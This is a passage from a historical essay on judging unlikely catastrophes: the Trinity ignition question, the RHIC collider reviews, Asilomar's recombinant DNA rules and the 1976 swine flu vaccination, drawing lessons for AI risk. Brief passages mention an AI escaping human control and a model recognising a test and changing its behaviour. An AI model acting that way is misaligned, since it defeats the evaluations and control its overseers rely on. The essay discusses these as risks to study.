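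No bomb could have produced the conditions in which the safety factor was as low as 1.6. Wiescher and Langanke estimated the temperature of the heated air at a few million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, because the helium nuclei that carry much of the energy travel about 57 metres through air before they stop. Heating a ball of air of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball that large, escaping X-rays would also take extra energy from the electrons, which raises the safety factor further.

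Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded, however, that they could not rule out some less simple way for the air to burn. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

By then the test had taken place, on 16 July 1945. Before the explosion, which the army had code-named Trinity, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said the thought never crossed his mind that morning, and that he worried only about whether a component he had helped design would work. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior science administrator, had expected, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

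It is hard to tell how much of the reasoning in LA-602 existed before Trinity. Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" by then. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a fusion bomb would be, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the fusion bomb, so he had a motive to make the first test look riskier.

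The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. Fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke attribute the project to worry about hydrogen bombs, which could release up to a thousand times as much energy as Trinity. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told his team directly why the data mattered. The programme also measured reactions that Teller wanted to use in the hydrogen bomb, so safety was only part of the reason it was funded.

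### Compton's three in a million

The public first heard the story in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage that made the story famous. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that it came out "slightly less". In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied there: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

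Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe was almost certainly right about the figure. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), Kent points out that LA-602 contains no probability estimate and nothing from which a reader could derive one. Bethe also explained that Compton could have gone on worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones.

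It is less certain whether Compton really set such a limit. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected Buck's article, which made him look reckless with the future of humanity. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* adds that Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and was still lecturing in the last month of his life. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Later writers have also misreported the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a limit nine times stricter than the one Buck reported.

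If Compton did hold this view, he was accepting a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths. AI Impacts calculates this figure from a three-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Compton also told Buck that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, so the danger that might have justified the risk had already passed.

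Bethe dismissed the risk of ignition more firmly over the years. In a March 1946 article, he called public concern about a chain reaction in the air or sea "very well taken" (Bethe 1946), and Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". By 1976 he could point to the Oak Ridge measurements and three decades of tests, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb in 1961. Three years later, two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

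A few scientists and officials made the decision for everyone else. According to AI Impacts, one scientist complained that the risk had "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that every now and then someone there would notice it and ask about it again. Before the Navy's 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, which included an underwater explosion, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He feared the catastrophe less than a public backlash against science if people later learned that the evidence for safety had been thin. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but the tests went ahead that summer.

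### The collider and the Moon

Bridgman's worry came true on a small scale in 1999. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That July, a letter in *Scientific American* and an article in *The Sunday Times* raised the possibility that it would destroy the Earth. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wit Busza and three other physicists to review the danger. The European laboratory CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, published a second review by Arnon Dar and two colleagues.

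Both groups concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A disaster would require five things. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to make some. A lump would then have to survive being slowed down by the matter around it. Finally, it would have to attract ordinary nuclei, which are positively charged, and absorb them until it had consumed the planet. According to Kent, physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. If those arguments were wrong, though, the last two would be plausible.

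To avoid relying on theory alone, the reviewers looked for similar collisions that occur naturally. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that travel at least as fast as those in a collider. They have been hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If a million times as many such collisions have occurred naturally as RHIC will produce, and none has caused a disaster, then the chance that RHIC causes one is unlikely to be much above one in a million.

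The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it settled. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be almost at rest. Dar's group therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions made strangelets, some would move slowly, drift into stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often.

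Each group's bound depended on its assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up. The table gives the figures Kent reports for ten years of running, with the number of deaths each would imply for a world population of 6 billion.

| Review | Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Deaths implied at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version | survival of the Moon | 2 in 10 billion | 1.2 |
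| | | 2 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
| | | 2 in 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| Busza and colleagues, second version | survival of the Moon | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| | | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| | | 2 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | rate of supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Elsewhere in his paper, Kent gives the weakest bound in the second version as 1 in 100,000, which would halve the last figure for Busza's group to 60,000. Dar's group also derived a bound of 2 in a million for a slower disaster, in which the Earth is destroyed sometime in the next billion years.

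### A comfortable margin

Dar's group called their main result "a safe and stringent upper bound" and added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent showed that the bound does not support the second claim. It allows a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth in each ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs. Multiplying the two gives 1, so the bound would allow the destruction of the Earth over that period to be close to certain.

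In their first version, Busza and his colleagues wrote that even their two weaker bounds, one of which was 1 in 5,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the wording, they removed it and wrote in the second version, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", a judgement for which their physics gave them no basis. They also accepted that the bounds would fail if certain further pessimistic assumptions were true. They still thought the theoretical arguments were enough to rule out a strangelet disaster.

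The change came too late to affect the decision. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. The collider began operating in 2000. In October 2002, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the version that called the margin comfortable.

Kent's main objection was that both groups had looked at the probability and forgotten the size of the loss. Most people would ignore a personal risk of 2 in 100 million, which is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But if the same risk applies to everyone at once, the expected number of deaths is

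0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

Kent thought it clear that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a risk at the level of the bound should be at least as unacceptable, since people usually prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". His answer is weak because governments do the same multiplication whenever they use a value of a statistical life.

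A better defence of the reviewers is that 120 is the upper limit allowed by the supernova evidence alone, not an estimate. Kent himself says that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is right, and he deliberately left open whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient. His arithmetic therefore shows that the bounds did not justify the confidence physicists and officials had publicly placed in them, not that RHIC was dangerous.

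The arithmetic also suggests how much more checking would have been worth paying for. At Jones's $10 million a life, 120 lives are worth $1.2 billion, so someone who had no confidence in the theory and feared that the true risk was close to the bound should have been willing to pay up to that much to remove the risk. Kent thought further theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have tightened the bounds considerably.

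Kent also tried to work out what limit would be consistent with existing policy. Under British nuclear waste guidelines, operators were supposed to keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people until the chance of serious harm was below one in a million a year. The world's population is about a billion times larger than a group of five, so Kent divided the limit by a billion and got one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowered it to 10⁻²² a year.

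Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Kent put that natural risk at roughly one in a billion a year. Dar's main bound, spread over ten years, is two in a billion a year, which narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejected the standard itself, writing that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

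### When the argument itself is wrong

A limit of one in a quadrillion raises a problem that more physics cannot easily solve, because no one can be that confident in any argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg express the difficulty with a standard formula from probability theory:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A is the event that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A), the figure given in a safety review, is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the probability that the argument contains an error, and P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if it does.

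Suppose a review puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of faulty reasoning adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The overall risk is then about a thousand times what the review reported, and with 6 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 6 to about 6,000. If the reviewers improved their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the overall risk would hardly change.

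The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A flaw in the argument does not make disaster likely. If this probability were only one in a million, the overall risk would be about two in a billion, twice the review's estimate.

The formula helps to explain the disagreement between Bethe and Compton. When Bethe called ignition impossible, he was giving P(X|A). He had done the calculation and trusted it, so for him the second term was negligible. Compton had not seen the calculation and had more reason to ask whether it might be wrong. If he allowed a one in a thousand chance of error, his limit of three in a million would have required the chance of ignition, if the calculation was wrong, to be below three in a thousand.

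Good physicists make such errors. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the same small group thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, and later discovered that this was very difficult. Overestimating how readily the reaction would start made no one less safe, but the error concerned almost the same physics in the same year. The collider reviews also changed, with Busza's group tightening all three of its bounds tenfold from one version to the next.

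Some errors affect the evidence itself. Busza's group cited a bound of 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would cause the vacuum of space to collapse into a different state. The bound relies on the fact that countless cosmic-ray collisions had not already caused such a collapse. AI Impacts doubts this reasoning because a collapse would have left nobody to observe it, so physicists would find none in their past whether collapses are common or rare.

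Adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk much more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. In the example above, this would bring the overall risk back down to about two in a billion. Kent pointed out that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments at RHIC were less independent than they looked, because the cosmic-ray bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions. One mistake could therefore undermine both. He wanted people with no stake in an experiment to check its safety well before it was due to start, against a risk limit agreed in advance.

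### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as the Los Alamos physicists did. In a 2025 paper, he and three of his students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

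The name is an odd choice because Compton's number is so doubtful. LA-602 reassured physicists without giving a probability, by showing that energy losses would exceed energy gains even under exaggerated assumptions.

The comparison came up again in July 2026, when employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a comment on the letter, Zhao said the wartime scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. A critic objected online that this gets the history wrong, because Teller's idea had failed in calculations long before Trinity and the physicists had good reason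 to think the bomb could not ignite the air.

The critic is right about 1945, but Zhao is partly right about 1942. Compton and Oppenheimer kept the project going while they still took the danger seriously, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. They also concluded that experiments were needed, but the test took place without those experiments. Competition with Germany led them to accept less checking than they had thought necessary, even though the atmosphere turned out not to be in danger.

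The analogy does not extend to the calculation that Tegmark asks for. Teller's colleagues knew which reactions could release energy and how hot gas loses it, and where they lacked a measurement, they could use a value that was almost certainly too high. AI Impacts observes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, because their theory of intelligence is far weaker than nuclear physics was and nobody has dealt with a system more capable than all humans. The estimates it collected range from about 1 per cent to near certainty. Without a theory, a researcher who wants to be cautious does not know which quantities to overestimate or by how much.

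In the terms of Ord and his colleagues, the chance that the argument is wrong was tiny for LA-602 but may be one in two for AI. Suppose a company used a model of its AI's behaviour to calculate a risk of one in a million, and the model was as likely to be wrong as right. If the risk would be 10 per cent with the model wrong, the overall risk is about 5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the case that the company did not calculate. Tegmark's 90 per cent also depends on a model that may be wrong.

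AI researchers have not settled what risk they would accept either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent, if success meant learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is more than 6,000 times Compton's reported limit, and AI Impacts equates a risk of that size with about 160 million expected deaths. But a limit can stop a project only if someone can show that the risk exceeds it, and nobody can yet show this for AI in a way that other experts have to accept. Biologists in the early 1970s could not calculate their risk in this way either, but they still halted some of their experiments.

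## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1982: caution when nobody could calculate the risk

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to make recombinant DNA, which combines pieces from different organisms, by joining bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students, Janet Mertz, wanted to know whether the combination would reproduce in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. That June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later described such research as being in a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg consulted other scientists and in the autumn postponed the step that involved bacteria. He did so because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe,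 according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The available evidence was mildly reassuring. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and by 1973 nobody had found a rise in cancer among the millions of people who received them. That January, Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the viruses they handled. Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would use up grant money and slow cancer research. He said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives a cure could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

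### The moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from different sources. His listeners voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could reproduce in bacteria.

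The committee acknowledged that it was judging a potential danger that nobody had demonstrated. It gave no probability and set no limit like Compton's three in a million. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2015 that members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk" but that "nobody could say zero risk". By then he knew that the work had proved safe, but the wording of the 1974 letter is consistent with his account.

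Every laboratory observed the moratorium, as far as anyone knows. A small suspected risk was enough to justify it partly because the pause disrupted little research. It covered only some experiments and was to last until a conference early the next year.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists returned to Asilomar on 24 February 1975. On the second day, a working group proposed detailed restrictions, and Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anyone believed the work could go ahead "with absolutely no hazard". He also promoted the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an idea that made agreement easier.

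A panel of lawyers spoke on the third evening, and one described how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, thought the lawyers strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The next morning the scientists agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, Boyer's Stanford collaborator. The following day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

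Fear of liability and outside regulation therefore helped produce the agreement. It is a much weaker explanation for Berg's decision in 1971, when few people outside the field had heard of the issue.

### Matching containment to suspected danger

NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explained that because the hazards were speculative, NIH would set containment high at first and lower it only if substantial evidence supported doing so.

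The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures. At P3, air flowed into the laboratory, not out. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind airlocks.

Biological containment had three levels, named after K-12, a strain of E. coli that laboratories had grown for decades and that rarely settles in the human gut. EK1 meant the standard strain. EK2 meant a version so weakened that no more than one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm this with animal tests.

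Each experiment needed one level of each kind. The table gives the requirements for some experiments in which scientists put DNA from another organism into K-12.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that swap genes with E. coli in nature and cause no disease | P1 and EK1 | nature has probably already tried the combination |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 | little likelihood of genes that harm people |
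| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 | unknown genes or hidden viruses |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 | genes and viruses most likely to act in people |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 | possible spread of infection |

Scientists could lower the physical or biological containment by one step if they first purified the piece of DNA they wanted and showed that it carried no harmful genes. NIH prohibited some experiments, including any that used genes for botulinum toxin or released altered organisms into the environment.

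These levels ranked the experiments by danger without giving any of them a probability of harm. The ranking was partly guesswork. By Fredrickson's account, the Asilomar group that dealt with DNA from animals and plants had assigned its containment conditions arbitrarily.

The burden fell mainly on laboratories. Many universities started building P3 facilities, and NIH converted abandoned germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland to the more expensive P4 standard, according to Time's *Doomsday*. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so a scientist who wanted to search human DNA for a gene needed one of the few P4 laboratories. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the field by two or three years at most. Fredrickson spent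 at least half his working time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978.

### The polyoma experiments

NIH also paid for tests of the danger. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two of its virologists, chose polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. They and their colleagues put the complete viral DNA into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. If gut bacteria could infect an animal with a virus they carried, this experiment had a good chance of detecting it, at little risk to the staff.

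To interpret the result, the team had to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), which Rowe and Martin co-wrote, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough to infect a mouse, but mice that ate microgram quantities did not become infected.

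Putting this virus's DNA into bacteria made it less dangerous. In the main experiments, mice that ate or were injected with the living bacteria stayed free of infection as long as the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA. Some constructions with two copies joined end to end did infect mice by injection, though far less readily than the virus itself.

How far such a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely the test was to reveal a real danger. Suppose a biologist thought there was a 10 per cent chance that altered gut bacteria could spread a virus, and that the mouse test would reveal this nine times in ten. The chance that the danger was real and the test missed it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance that there was no danger is 90 per cent. After a negative result, the biologist's estimate should be

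0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1 per cent

A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would lower the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. But if the first test had only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger, its negative result would lower the estimate only to 5.3 per cent. Polyoma in mice was a good test for viral infection but a poor one for bacteria that might make toxins or attack crops, so biologists needed other evidence about those bacteria.

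The rules delayed this research. Polyoma is an animal virus, so without an EK3 strain the experiment needed P4 containment. The first P4 laboratory for recombinant DNA opened only in 1978, at Fort Detrick, according to NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". But containment also made the research acceptable. *Trust in Science* explains that people who had called for a halt as a precaution needed a way to study the danger without running the risk they had warned about.

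### How the rules were relaxed

NIH made its first major relaxation on 22 December 1978, before the polyoma team published its results. Talbot, an NIH official, traces the change in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* to a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. By about 1978, scientists had also completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies without any sign of harm. The new rules lowered containment requirements for most experiments and exempted the safest from the guidelines.

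After that, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months through 27 August 1982. By then it had exempted many more experiments, lowered containment requirements again and dropped many requirements for prior approval. Talbot says NIH's risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes. Given the dates, the polyoma results probably contributed more to the revisions after 1978 than to the first one.

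The first revision of the 1976 guidelines took two and a half years because they contained no clear procedure for changing them. Walters thinks this was a bigger problem than their strictness, since any proposal to relax them looked like a violation. Politics also slowed the process. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, though none became law. NIH mailed its 1978 proposals to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. By early 1979 Singer, who had been among the first to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

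### Prudent or wasteful

Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that without data it had been sensible to be prudent. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also separates whether the scientists judged the risk correctly from whether their caution was reasonable. Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so people who had thought the risk smaller predicted better. But someone can ask for precautions against a disaster without thinking it likely. Grace found no strong argument for safety that scientists should have seen in 1975, and reported that scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better.

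The precautions also might not have worked. The weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month. Procedures that halve the escapes would halve the harm from a mild illness, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. Better laboratory habits were a more certain benefit, because many biochemists had entered the field without training in handling microbes.

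Other critics thought the scientists had considered too few dangers. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that they considered only experiments that scientists wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Stanford was already seeking to patent Cohen and Boyer's technique during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in NIH regulating research it also funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

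During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that biologists could not regulate their field wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Later events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the scientists had less to fear from the public than many of them thought. In 1976 the city council halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

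### The precedent and AI

Several conditions made caution easier. The field was small enough for many of its leaders to meet in one place. The guidelines originally bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but federal agencies paid for most of the work and could withdraw their grants. When Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients in 1980 without permission, he lost NIH funding. Biologists could also test the danger in small steps, starting with weakened bacteria and a mouse virus, and relax one requirement at a time.

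The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, commissioned Grace's study to find out whether Asilomar was the success people remembered and what it could teach about AI (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Grace found that the dangers of recombinant DNA and AI were both new, hard to assess, and potentially too severe for people to learn from mistakes. But eminent biologists led the effort at Asilomar, and they dealt with experiments they could already do. In 2015, AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk, and most of that work concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since narrowed, as leading AI scientists now give warnings themselves and many expect the danger much sooner.

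Testing in small steps is harder for AI. An AI model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a mouse could not do, so a good result should lower the estimated risk less than a good result in mice would. Developers also cannot be sure that a result from today's model will hold for a stronger one.

The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived the argument about Asilomar. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) described Berg's reluctance to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm. *Asilomar Returns* reported that scientists also met again to discuss newer dangers, including biotechnology that uses AI. Funders have less power over that work than NIH had in 1976. In 1986, federal agencies still spent slightly more than industry on health research in the United States, but by 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion a year and the agencies $13.4 billion. Private money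 also pays for most frontier AI, so a government could not enforce a similar pause by withholding grants alone.

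## Governments and unlikely disasters: swine flu in 1976 and the search for asteroids

In February 1976, government scientists identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus they blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. One recruit had died, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 others had caught the virus. Doctors who looked for it outside the base traced every case they found to pigs. Within six weeks, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for money to vaccinate everyone in the United States.

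The pandemic never came. In 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to study what his department could learn from the episode. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair*, uses files and interviews to reconstruct the decision, including what the experts had privately believed about the risk.

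### From 2 per cent to "will"

The government's advisers on vaccines met on 10 March 1976 at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but none told the others his figure. Few expected the disease to be as severe as in 1918, since doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had a separate, equally low probability in mind that the disease would be severe. If a pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of happening and a 2 per cent chance of then being as deadly as 1918, the combined chance would be 1 in 2,500.

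These odds disappeared as the proposal moved towards the president.

| Date in 1976 | Who | What they conveyed about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Vaccine advisers | 2 to 20 per cent for a pandemic, unspoken |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of CDC, in a memo | a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a health official, to David Mathews, the health secretary | probability "unknown" |
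| 15 March | Mathews, in a note to the budget director | the virus "will kill one million Americans" |
| 22 March | Theodore Cooper, the senior health official, to Ford | no number, though he once offered "one to 99" |
| 24 March | Ford, to the public | "a very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give numbers. Neustadt and Fineberg explain in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that many doctors thought it unprofessional to state a judgement they could not call scientific, especially in front of laymen. Ford looked for dissent. He gathered leading scientists at the White House, asked for a show of hands, and offered to hear doubts in private. Every hand went up and nobody came to see him, although one expert later regretted keeping quiet.

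A numerical estimate of the probability might not have changed the decision to act. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" had to mean a probability greater than zero, and that this was enough. He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 per cent. An estimate would have been more useful for deciding how much to do and when to reconsider.

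### Making the vaccine and giving it

One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, wanted to make the vaccine but wait for more evidence before injecting it into 200 million people. According to a reporter who was there, Alexander asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question.

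CDC's staff had a serious argument against waiting. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, while infection causes illness within days, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of the virus reappearing. Neither claim was tested, but air travellers might well have spread a pandemic across the country before a two-month campaign was finished.

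Only the decision to manufacture was urgent. Vaccine makers grew the virus in fertilised hens' eggs, and Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that farmers would soon have slaughtered the roosters, halting production for months. Sencer's memo combined manufacturing and vaccination in a single "go or no go" decision, to be made within two weeks. He asked for $134 million, of which $100 million was for vaccine, so storing the vaccine instead of using it would have saved at most about a quarter of the money. The main advantage of storing it was that officials could still have discarded the vaccine before giving anyone an injection that could not be undone.

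Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials mainly for not deciding in advance what evidence, and by when, would make them change the plan, and what they would do instead. For example, Sencer could have tied the start of vaccination to a second outbreak of a stated size. Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg accepted that the December review might count as a real one, but not the other two. By the summer, months had passed without an outbreak, but Cooper was still telling Ford that a pandemic was possible, and Ford had no agreed standard for judging whether the case for vaccination had weakened.

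The day before vaccinations began, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an economic analysis based partly on a poll of experts. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took precautions. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected loss is $1.2 billion, many times the cost of the programme. At 2 per cent, it is $120 million, slightly less than the programme's budget. The advisers' unspoken range of probabilities therefore included some at which mass vaccination was a bargain and some at which it was not worth the money.

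Schoenbaum and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance of a swine flu epidemic and found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59 per cent of them accepted the vaccine. In the end, some small states vaccinated 80 per cent of their adults, while others vaccinated no more than 10 per cent.

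### Why the programme stopped

Vaccinations started on 1 October, after manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received it, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

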